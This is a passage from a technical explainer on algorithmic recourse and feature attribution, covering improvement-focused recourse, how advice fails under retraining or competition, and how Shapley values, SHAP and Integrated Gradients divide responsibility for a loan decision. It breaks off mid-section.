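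Improvement-focused recourse instead selects the easiest action that gives the person at least a probability γ of the good outcome itself. Only acting on a cause of the outcome can raise that probability, so the method would recommend vaccination and never cough drops. It can tailor the estimate to the individual if a full causal model is available. If there is only a diagram of what affects what, and there are no hidden common causes, it can still estimate the average effect among people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. The hospital could then tell a visitor how likely vaccination is to get someone from their zip code admitted.

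Improvement also leads to acceptance if the model remains accurate after people act. Suppose the model accepts anyone whose predicted probability is above t, and let η be the share of people it accepts after they act. Their average prediction is γ. Accepted people have predictions of at most 1 and the others at most t, so γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% get accepted. With γ = 0.75, the guarantee falls to 50%.

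König and colleagues compared the methods in simulations where they knew the true causal model. In the results below, both causal methods aimed for a success probability of 95%. The column for other models gives the acceptance rate under models retrained on the same data with similar accuracy.

| Simulation | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by other models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
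| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |
| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.1 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
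| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |

In the programming simulation, the two acceptance-focused methods recommended polishing one's profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. In the last simulation, people had no way to game the prediction, but only about half of them improved under the acceptance-focused methods, because these methods stop as soon as the predicted probability reaches 50%.

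One objection is that the advice that made people better programmers took about 100 times as much effort as causal recourse, and someone who needs a job now may prefer the easier option. König and colleagues reply that an employer who promises to honor the easier advice commits itself to hiring unqualified people, and that without a promise the applicant may do the work and gain nothing. They accept that gaming a model can be justified if the model's task is morally questionable. They also recommend giving people other explanations for contesting a decision, for example when the model has relied on a spurious link to their country of origin.

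### When the lender changes its model

Lenders regularly retrain their models, which can invalidate advice even if the data stay the same, as the table's column for other models shows. In the programming simulation, a third of the people who followed causal recourse would have failed under another, equally accurate model. Almost all of the Covid advice remained valid after retraining although nobody improved, so validity after retraining is not evidence of improvement.

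Changes in the data over time or between places can also invalidate advice, and researchers have proposed many methods to make it more robust. One method, ROAR, looks for actions that still work after plausible changes to the model. *RecourseBench* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce ROAR's results, in which 36 of 72 measurements came within 15% of the originals. The share of recommendations that stayed valid was generally close to the published figures, but the effort they required often differed. For SNS, which looks for recommendations whose neighbors also get the desired decision, 17 of 36 measurements came within 15%. Some of the failures may not reflect a problem with the method, because a relative difference is undefined when the original value is zero. The overall trends supported the method's claims.

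A lender may also withdraw a model. A refused applicant who has since raised her income and savings could then return to find that the bank uses different features. König and colleagues hold that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or carry a clear expiration date. If following the advice actually makes people more likely to repay, the lender gives up little by making this promise, because an accurate new model should approve them anyway.

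### When applicants cause the change

Applicants who follow the advice can change the data on which the lender retrains its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers by their degrees and GitHub activity. A degree is a cause of skill, whereas activity is an effect of it. If the company tells rejected applicants to be more active, many may use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops indicating skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and the company rejects them again.

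They call recourse performatively valid if the best model retrained on any mixture of old and new data still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted. They prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, recourse can be invalid in this way for only two reasons. The advice may change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or such an effect may influence the original decision or the choice of advice.

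This dependence can invalidate even the advice to get a degree. In an example from König and colleagues, half the applicants have a degree. Applicants also have a hidden trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The model accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor activity.

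The people the model rejects all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all earn degrees, only the 18% with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. If this whole group makes up 20% of the new training data, only 43% of people with a degree and GitHub activity are qualified, and the retrained model rejects all of them, including those who had a degree from the start. Earning a degree helped some people become qualified, but the advice still failed because it went only to people with low autonomy.

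König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if it targets only causes and the hidden factors are new each time, like the weather on the day of an assessment. Such advice also stays valid if the hidden factors stay the same and a person's features reveal just as much about them after the action as before. This second condition holds, for example, if the hidden factors simply add to the effects of the features.

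They also ran experiments on five kinds of simulated data and on a model of first-year college grades. A third of the retraining data came from people who had acted on their advice. For the college model, the acceptance rate among these people fell by nearly 80% under counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. Under improvement-focused recourse, it stayed the same in every setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiments show how badly advice can fail when gaming is easy, but not how often this happens with real lenders.

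### When places are limited

Advice can fail even if the lender never retrains its model. Suppose the bank from the loan example can afford only 100 loans. Forty applicants score 90 and sixty score 50, so the threshold is 50. The bank then advises eighty refused applicants to raise their income and savings, and all of them reach 60. It lends to the forty applicants who score 90 and draws lots to allocate the remaining sixty loans among the eighty who now score 60. A quarter of the people who followed the advice are refused again. The sixty applicants who score 50 are also refused, although they would have received loans if the bank had given no advice.

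In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) proposes taking the future threshold into account when choosing whom to advise and what score they should aim for. In tests on four real and two synthetic data sets, this could get considerably more refused people accepted than telling everyone to reach the old threshold. Individual targets achieved the highest acceptance rates but required more effort from people. A single target for everyone was often the better compromise when a low or medium acceptance rate was enough.

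If the number of places is fixed, each of these extra acceptances takes a place from somebody else. With individual targets, the lender may also ask more of one applicant than of another with the same score, and some applicants get no recommendation.

### Whether recourse makes decisions less accurate

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) argue in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that offering recourse can do harm even if everyone who acts on it truly improves. They consider a lender with the most accurate model possible, which approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Refusing an applicant with a 10% chance of repaying is a mistake 10% of the time. If she takes the easiest action that gets her approved, her chance rises only to 50%, so approving her is a mistake half the time. They prove that recourse of this kind always increases such a model's error rate.

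In one numerical example, the model refuses half the population and has an error rate of about 12%. If all the refused people move to the threshold and truly improve, the error rate rises to 31%. The people who moved account for 25 percentage points of this, and those the model had already approved account for 6. If the people who moved did not improve at all, the error rate would be 50%, because the lender would approve everyone and half of them would not repay.

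Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. On census data, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21% to 30% with the search method from Wachter and colleagues. There were exceptions, including a model made of many decision trees, whose error rate fell from 15% to 5% with the same search. Nobody knows what these people's outcomes would have been after acting, so the researchers estimated them with another model.

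A lender could protect itself by raising the threshold. Suppose any applicant can gain up to 10 points. If the lender raises its threshold from 50 to 60, the same people get loans as without recourse, but those who start between 50 and 60 now have to act first. If the action makes them more likely to repay, the lender makes fewer mistakes. Otherwise, accuracy is unchanged and the applicants have wasted their effort.

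Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliable enough for wide use, but the error rate leaves out much of the benefit. In their numerical example, the share of people who would repay rises from 50% to about 69% if everyone truly improves, even though the model makes more mistakes. Their result also depends on advice that takes applicants only as far as the decision threshold. If an applicant went from a 10% to a 95% chance of repaying, the lender's risk of a mistake would fall from 10% to 5%. Improvement-focused recourse can be designed to aim for that, though it requires more of the applicant. In 2020, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano defended recourse on grounds unrelated to accuracy, arguing that people need to be able to reverse bad decisions in order to plan their lives and trust the institutions that judge them.

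### Unequal costs between groups

Recourse can be much harder for one group than for another, as it was for the young adults missing from the training data in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. In 2019, Vivek Gupta and others proposed measuring such gaps by comparing how far each group's refused members are from the threshold on average.

The earlier example of discrimination through income has such a gap. People with A = 1 earn an extra 10 (in thousands), and the lender approves incomes of 45 or more. Refused people with A = 0 earn between 30 and 45, so they are 7.5 short on average, while refused people with A = 1 earn between 40 and 45 and are 2.5 short on average. The counterfactually fair rule subtracts the extra 10 and requires 40, so refused people in both groups are 5 short on average.

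Two people at the same distance from approval can still need different amounts of effort to reach it. Suppose each has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 in the example from Karimi and colleagues. One saves 30% of any raise. The other belongs to a group whose members more often support relatives, and saves 10%. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points to the first person's score and 1.5 to the second's, so the first needs a raise of $10,000 to be approved and the second needs about $16,700. The lender's model gives both the same score now, and a paired test would not detect a problem.

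Julius von Kügelgen and others therefore proposed a causal test in 2022 of whether recourse would have been harder for the same person if they had belonged to another group. The test has the same difficulties as counterfactual fairness with changing someone's race or sex. They also pointed out that, instead of changing the model, a government could make the action itself easier for the disadvantaged group, for example with subsidies.

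## The attribution question: dividing responsibility among the features

An applicant with a clean record, high income and high savings scores 90, and the refused applicant scores 20. An attribution divides this 70-point shortfall among the three features. Changing one feature at a time doesn't do this, because the changes in score don't add up to 70. The applicant who scores 90 loses 30 points if she loses any one of her three advantages, and the three losses add up to 90. The refused applicant's gains from each advantage alone are 30, 10 and 10 points, which add up to 50.

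The mismatch comes from the 20 points of interaction between income and savings, which the first calculation counts twice and the second leaves out. The payment record accounts for 30 points, and income and savings for at least 10 each, but the formula doesn't determine how to divide the other 20.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among several players. Here the players are the features. For each order of the features, we start from the baseline (1, 1, 1), switch the features one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and record how many points the score loses at each step. We then average each feature's losses over all the orders.

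| Order of switching | Lost at C | Lost at H | Lost at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, H, S | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| C, S, H | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| H, C, S | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| H, S, C | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| S, C, H | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| S, H, C | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| **Average** | **30** | **20** | **20** |

Whichever of income and savings switches first gets all 20 shared points. Each switches first in half of the orders, so each gets 10 of them on average.

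The general formula groups together the orders that lead to the same comparison. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T))

The sum runs over every set T of features that doesn't include i, and |T| is the number of features in T. v(T) is the change in the output when the features in T have switched and the others are still at the baseline. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. For income, the possible sets are the empty set, {C}, {S} and {C, S}, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The losses are 30, 30, 10 and 10, and their weighted sum is 20.

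The usual argument for this formula is that no other rule has certain desirable properties, or axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the four standard ones:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.
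- Symmetry: two features that play the same role in the formula, and have the same baseline values and the same actual values, get equal shares.

In the loan example, we can derive the answer from these axioms without going through the orders. By linearity, we can attribute 30C, 10H, 10S and 20HS separately and add the results. In 30C, H and S are dummies, so efficiency gives all 30 points to C. Similarly, H gets the 10 points from 10H, and S gets the 10 from 10S. In 20HS, C is a dummy, and symmetry gives H and S 10 points each. The totals are 30 for C, 20 for H and 20 for S.

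Symmetry is the easiest of the four to dispute. If higher income leads people to save, one could argue that income should always switch first. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a variant, the asymmetric Shapley value, that uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. This variant would divide the 70 points into 30 for C, 30 for H and 10 for S.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) objects to equal splitting for a different reason. In its example, an applicant has no checking account and a poor credit history, and fixing both adds more than the sum of the separate effects. If this extra benefit appears only once the applicant has an account, Belahcen and Mussard think the account should get more than half of it. Their method cuts each change into many small steps and applies Shapley's rule to the steps. On German credit data, this changed the ranking of the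 features in 12.3% of cases. Some features, such as having a checking account, have no intermediate values, so the method has to fill in their steps by mixing the model's outputs at the two ends.

The shares also depend on which output we divide. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that even the most important feature could differ depending on whether they explained a model's probability, the logarithm of the odds or the final yes-or-no decision. If we divide the refused applicant's decision instead of her score, all the responsibility in each order goes to the feature whose switch turns the approval into a refusal. This is C in four of the six orders, H in one and S in one, so the payment record is responsible for two-thirds of the refusal, compared with 43% of the lost points.

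### What the baseline means

The division into 30, 20 and 20 explains why the applicant scored less than someone with every advantage. She could also compare herself with other people whom the bank approves:

| Baseline (C, H, S) | Baseline score | Shortfall | C | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 90 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

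All three rows are correct. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the applicant's case can't explain any difference between them, so its attribution is zero. The payment record therefore accounts for all of the shortfall in one row and none of it in another.

We can also average the shares over many baselines, such as all the bank's past customers. The shares then depend on how common each value is. If 90% of the customers have a clean record, the applicant's record gets 0.9 × 30 = 27 points of the shortfall. If only 10% have one, it gets 3 points, although a clean record would add 30 points to her score in either case. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this dependence sensible, because a feature at its average value doesn't explain why an output differs from the average. But a reader who sees a share of 3 points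 could easily conclude that the bank hardly cares about payment records.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline to suit the purpose. For an applicant who wants to know what to work on, they recommend a baseline that matches her on everything she can't change, so that only changeable features get a share. For the refused applicant, whose missed payments will stay on file for years, that baseline is (0, 1, 1). The resulting attribution is useful for planning, but it explains the refusal poorly because it gives no share to her missed payments, the only feature that would have changed the decision by itself.

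A lender could use the same technique to hide the role of any feature, including a protected attribute, by choosing a baseline with the applicant's own value for that feature. A party with an interest in the answer therefore shouldn't choose the baseline. The person asking could name the comparison she cares about, or a rule could fix the baseline before anyone knows the case. Either way, the explanation should state the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) holds that every attribution depends on such assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

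### Quantitative input influence

In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick proposed quantitative input influence. To find a feature's influence, the method replaces the person's value for that feature with one drawn at random from the population, regardless of the person's other features, and measures how much a quantity of interest changes.

Suppose half of the bank's customers have a clean record, half have a high income and half have high savings. Randomizing the refused applicant's payment record gets her approved half the time. Randomizing only her income or only her savings never gets her approved, so neither has any influence alone. Randomizing both independently gets her approved a quarter of the time. Datta and colleagues therefore measure the influence of sets of features as well as single ones, and use the Shapley value to average a feature's contribution over many sets.

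The quantity of interest can also be a difference between groups. In the earlier example of discrimination through income, the lender approved 25% of the people with A = 0 and 75% of those with A = 1, without reading A. If we give everyone a randomly drawn income, this gap disappears. Randomizing A in the lender's files doesn't change it, so the method attributes the whole gap to income. The method doesn't show why the groups' incomes differ, or whether the lender is justified in using income.

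### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that six existing attribution methods, including LIME, all express a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They argued that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties. The first is that the sum must equal the model's output, and the second is that a missing feature must get zero. The third, consistency, means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its number must not fall.

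The argument had a gap, because the Shapley values are not the only attributions with all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1. Always switching the features in the same order, instead of averaging over orders, also satisfies the three properties, but it gives all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley values divide it equally. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that the answer is unique once we add a symmetry condition, so fairness between features has to be assumed.

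Exact calculation has to cover every set of features, which soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of sets by adapting LIME. LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Its designers chose those weights by judgment. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the fitted numbers equal the Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of the n features gets the weight

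(n − 1) / (number of sets of size k × k × (n − k))

The copies that show a feature acting almost alone or with almost all the others present get the most weight. With ten features, a copy that keeps only one gets 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. For decision trees, TreeSHAP is faster and can calculate the values exactly.

### Filling in absent features

To calculate v(T), SHAP has to fill in values for the features outside T. Marginal filling-in takes these values from randomly chosen past customers. Conditional filling-in takes them only from past customers who match the applicant on the features in T. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling-in, but used marginal filling-in as an approximation because it is much easier to calculate.

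If the features are independent, the two approaches give the same result. To see how they differ otherwise, suppose that half of the bank's past customers had both a high income and high savings, that the other half had neither, and that payment records were unrelated to either. As we saw earlier, at least three formulas then give identical scores for every past customer. For the refused applicant, low income and low savings together account for 20 points of the shortfall from the average score. The two approaches divide those points as follows:

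| Part of the formula that uses H and S | Marginal: H | Marginal: S | Conditional: H | Conditional: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10H + 10S + 20HS | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40H | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 40S | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In the row for 40H, conditional filling-in gives savings 10 points, although the formula never uses savings. If savings switch first, the method averages over only the customers with low savings. They all have low incomes too, so the average score drops by 20 before income has switched.

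Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They argue that an attribution should describe what causes the program's output, and the causes are the values in its input fields. Setting one field by hand doesn't change the others, so the absent fields should keep their ordinary distribution. This argument doesn't require knowing how income and savings affect each other in the world. Filling in the absent fields this way also avoids false alarms. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that an auditor using conditional filling-in could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a forbidden feature. They trained a model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional filling-in also gave credit to the other seven.

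Conditional filling-in also has a practical weakness when features take many values. If no other customer has exactly the applicant's income, matching on income leaves only the applicant herself. If all her values are unique, whichever feature switches first gets the whole difference, and all the features end up with equal shares. Matching on similar values instead of identical ones helps, but the result then depends on what counts as similar.

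One argument for conditional filling-in is that the marginal approach needs invented inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) illustrates the problem with handwritten digits, where combining some pixels of one image with the rest of another produces pictures unlike any real digit. In the loan example, the differences between the rows under marginal filling-in come entirely from combinations of income and savings that no past customer had. Those combinations are irrelevant to someone who wants to know which facts about real customers go with a high score.

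Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each approach suits a different purpose, and ran an experiment for each. In the loan experiment, they trained a model to predict default, then set each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the features that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal Shapley values. The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

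The other experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The model was a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional filling-in shared the credit within such groups, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal filling-in did. But Chen and colleagues also solved the problem by training a different type of model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, and explaining it with marginal filling-in.

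Giving credit to unused features can also be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and conditional filling-in still gave that feature a share of the credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. It would also give the protected attribute A a share in the income example, where a paired test finds nothing. But it can't show whether a model uses a protected attribute or only something correlated with it.

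A third approach uses a causal model of the world. *Causal Shapley Values* lets the absent features respond to the ones that have switched. If income affects savings but not the reverse, income and savings get 10 points each under the formula with 40S, because low income reduces the score by reducing savings. Under the formula with 40H, savings get nothing, because changing them affects neither income nor the score. Like Chen and colleagues, *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) holds that the choice among the three approaches depends on the purpose.

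Practice is still divided between the conditional and marginal approaches. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional approach as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the marginal one. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found another variant clearest. That variant draws a value for each absent feature separately, which creates even more impossible combinations than the ordinary marginal approach, so clarity is not a good guide to choosing a method.

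### Integrated Gradients

For neural networks with thousands of inputs, a common alternative is Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced. Instead of switching features one at a time, it moves all of them together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, and adds up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Each feature's share is its change from x′ to x multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line between them. The shares add up to the difference in output between x and x′. This solves the earlier problem of the network whose gradient is zero at an input of 2. The path from 0 to 2 crosses the part where the output rises, so the feature gets the full credit of 1. In practice, the method computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line, and users can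 check its accuracy by comparing the sum of the shares with the actual difference in output.

If we let the loan model's features take any value between 0 and 1, the slope for income is 10 + 20S. On the way from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0), S falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the slope averages 20 and income gets 20 points. Savings also get 20 and the record gets 30, the same as with Shapley values.

This agreement depends on how the formula is written. S is always 0 or 1, so S² equals S, and replacing 20HS with 20HS² changes neither the score of any real applicant nor the Shapley values. But Integrated Gradients now gives income 16.7 points and savings 23.3, because the formulas differ at the intermediate values on the line. Integrated Gradients is therefore better suited to features that vary continuously, such as pixels.

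Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even for continuous features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers a model that returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the first feature is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output rises only when both features have switched from their baseline values to their input values. The paper calls the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

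The original argument for the straight line was that it is the only single path that always treats symmetric features equally. Later researchers found counterexamples to the original paper's broader claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. As with Shapley values, someone who prefers another division can reject one of the axioms.

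The choice of baseline matters here as well. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that contains no information and that the network scores near zero. A low score alone isn't enough, because a picture of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change might score zero for "elephant", but the attributions would then partly reflect that change. The usual black image also has a drawback. The formula always gives zero to a pixel that matches the baseline, so black pixels in the photograph get no attribution, even if the object to recognize is a black cat.

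### Responsibility that doesn't add up to a total

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of responsibility in 2004 that doesn't divide anything. A feature's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this feature would be decisive. Those other changes must leave the outcome as it is. In an election that a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of her supporters has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If she wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

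For the refused applicant, changing the payment record is enough by itself to change the decision, so k is 0 and the payment record's responsibility is 1. Changing income matters only after savings have changed, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of ½. These responsibilities add up to 2. The total can exceed 1 because several features can each be fully responsible for the same outcome.

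This measure is based on the decision, not the number of points. If the bank raised its threshold to 65, only an applicant with all three advantages would get a loan. The other two features would then have to change before any one feature became decisive, so all three would have a responsibility of ⅓. The Shapley values for the score would still be 30, 20 and 20.

Logic provides another account. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set must break the guarantee. If C and H are 0, the highest possible score is 30, so {C, H} is a sufficient reason for the refusal. {C, S} is also one, but {H, S} is not, because an applicant with low income and low savings can still reach 50 with a clean record. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*,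 call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason and necessary if it belongs to all of them. For this refusal, all three features are relevant and only the payment record is necessary.

Sufficient reasons require no baseline and no rule for sharing points. They are closely related to recourse, because any change that reverses the decision must alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason. Clearing the record does this, and so does raising both income and savings. A necessary feature is one that could reverse the decision if it alone changed. Checking whether a yes-or-no feature is necessary takes one extra run of the model.

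The drawback is that the guarantee has to hold for every combination of the other features, including ones that never occur. A model can also have a very large number of sufficient reasons. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding them can be computationally hard even for models with fully visible rules, although it is feasible in some restricted cases.

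### Credit for logically irrelevant features

The logical account has led to a criticism of Shapley values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes report that earlier work found cases where Shapley values were non-zero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones.

In the loan model, an irrelevant feature can get a share. The bank approves an applicant with a clean record, low income and low savings, who has a score of 50. Her record guarantees approval by itself, so it is the only relevant feature. If all eight possible inputs are equally common, the average approval rate is ⅝, and her approval, counted as 1, is ⅜ above it. When this difference is divided among the features, the payment record gets 11/24, while income and savings get −1/24 each. They count against her even though they could not have affected the decision once her record was clean.

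These negative shares don't help an applicant who wants to know what decided her own case, though they can be defended as correct answers to a different question. Among all possible applicants, those with low incomes are less likely to get a loan, and the Shapley value includes this comparison because it averages over orders in which income switches before the payment record.

Another reply is to change what the formula divides. If v(T) is 1 when the values in T guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise, irrelevant features always get zero. With this v, the approved applicant's record gets all the credit, and the refused applicant's features get ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. The problem therefore lies in the choice of v, and Shapley's averaging rule doesn't need to change. In 2024, Joao Marques-Silva, one of the main critics, and others proposed modified SHAP scores that similarly build on sufficient reasons.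 However, checking whether values guarantee a decision is much harder than averaging outputs.

### Different attributions for the same prediction

Because so many choices are open, different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Satyapriya Krishna and others of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they may use different baselines or fill in absent features differently.

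Attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 data sets. The study compared the models' SHAP values in pairs, using only cases where all five models gave the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

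The explanations differed in the features that people are most likely to read about. On census data, XGBoost's main features for predicting income were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only in the logistic regression explanation, although the two models made the same prediction for every person in the comparison.

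The study probably overstates how much of this is due to the type of model. It used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the difference between these methods. When it applied LIME to both types on five of the data sets, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26. The models were also only roughly equal in accuracy, from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost. As a control, the study trained XGBoost repeatedly with different random seeds and found a correlation of 1.000. But XGBoost's default settings involve almost no randomness, so the runs probably produced the same model each time.

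Some disagreement is unavoidable, however good the calculation is, because marginal filling-in correctly gives the bank's three formulas different attributions. If the bank could have used any of the three, an applicant's explanation depends on a choice that had nothing to do with her. The study suggests computing the average correlation across several accurate models before giving anyone an explanation. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. A low average is a reason not to read the explanation as a fact about borrowers in general, though the explanation may still be correct for the bank's actual model.

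### Uses that call for attribution

A statement of reasons calls for attribution because it concerns a decision already made. Recourse would leave out the refused applicant's payment record because she can't change it, though it was the largest factor. A sensitivity test covers only the changes someone thought to specify. Marginal filling-in is the better choice for attribution in this case, since the statement should mention only features the lender's model used. If the statement explains a refusal, it makes sense to divide the decision rather than the score, or to list the sufficient reasons, because dividing the score can give a large share to a feature that made no difference to the outcome.

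Developers need attribution for debugging when they don't yet know what to test. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a given target. Integrated Gradients gave several atoms in the same molecule identical shares, although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design that kept it from fully combining information about atoms with information about their bonds. A developer who finds a suspicious feature this way can then test it by changing the input.

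Scientists use a model only as a means of learning about the world, so it can help them to credit features the model doesn't use. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study the proteins that switch genes on and off. A model may predict a cell's state from the genes that such a protein controls, and ordinary methods then credit those genes instead of the protein. Their method adds known causal links between the features to Integrated Gradients, so part of the credit goes to the cause. On simulated cells, for which they knew the true network of causes, it identified the controlling proteins more accurately than the other methods they tested. Crediting unused features would be a defect in a lender's statement of reasons, because an applicant could receive a reason that the lender's model didn't use.

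## Why the answer to one question can mislead on another

A correct attribution can suggest the wrong change even when the model has only one feature. Let the model be f(z) = 0.75z² − z, with z = 1 in this case and z = 0 at the baseline. The output is −0.25 in this case and 0 at the baseline, and since z is the only feature, its attribution is −0.25. The slope at z = 1 is 1.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.5, so a small increase in z raises the output. At z = 1.2 the output is −0.12, and at z = 0.8 it is −0.32. Someone who wants a higher output might lower z slightly because its attribution is negative, and this would reduce the output.

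Both numbers are correct. As z goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to about −0.33 at z = ⅔ and then rises. The attribution compares the outputs at the two ends of this path, while the slope describes how the output changes near one end. A person who needs an output of 0 can get there by lowering z by 1 or raising it by ⅓, so the shorter route is to raise z, which the attribution seems to rule out.

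Interactions cause the same problem. Compared with someone who has all three advantages, the refused applicant's Shapley values are 30 for her payment record, 20 for income and 20 for savings. The bank's formula is not the only one that produces these numbers:

| Formula | Her score | Baseline score | Shares (C, H, S) | Her score with a high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 30C + 10H + 10S + 20HS | 20 | 90 | 30, 20, 20 | 30, refused |
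| 20 + 30C + 20H + 20S | 20 | 90 | 30, 20, 20 | 40, refused |
| 20 + 30C + 30H + 30S − 20HS | 20 | 90 | 30, 20, 20 | 50, approved |

Even if she knows both scores and all three shares, she can't tell whether a better-paid job would get her the loan.

### Attribution and guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions can fail in this way at any input, as long as the model could be complicated enough. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP. "Complete" is their name for the efficiency axiom, which requires the shares to add up to the whole difference. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

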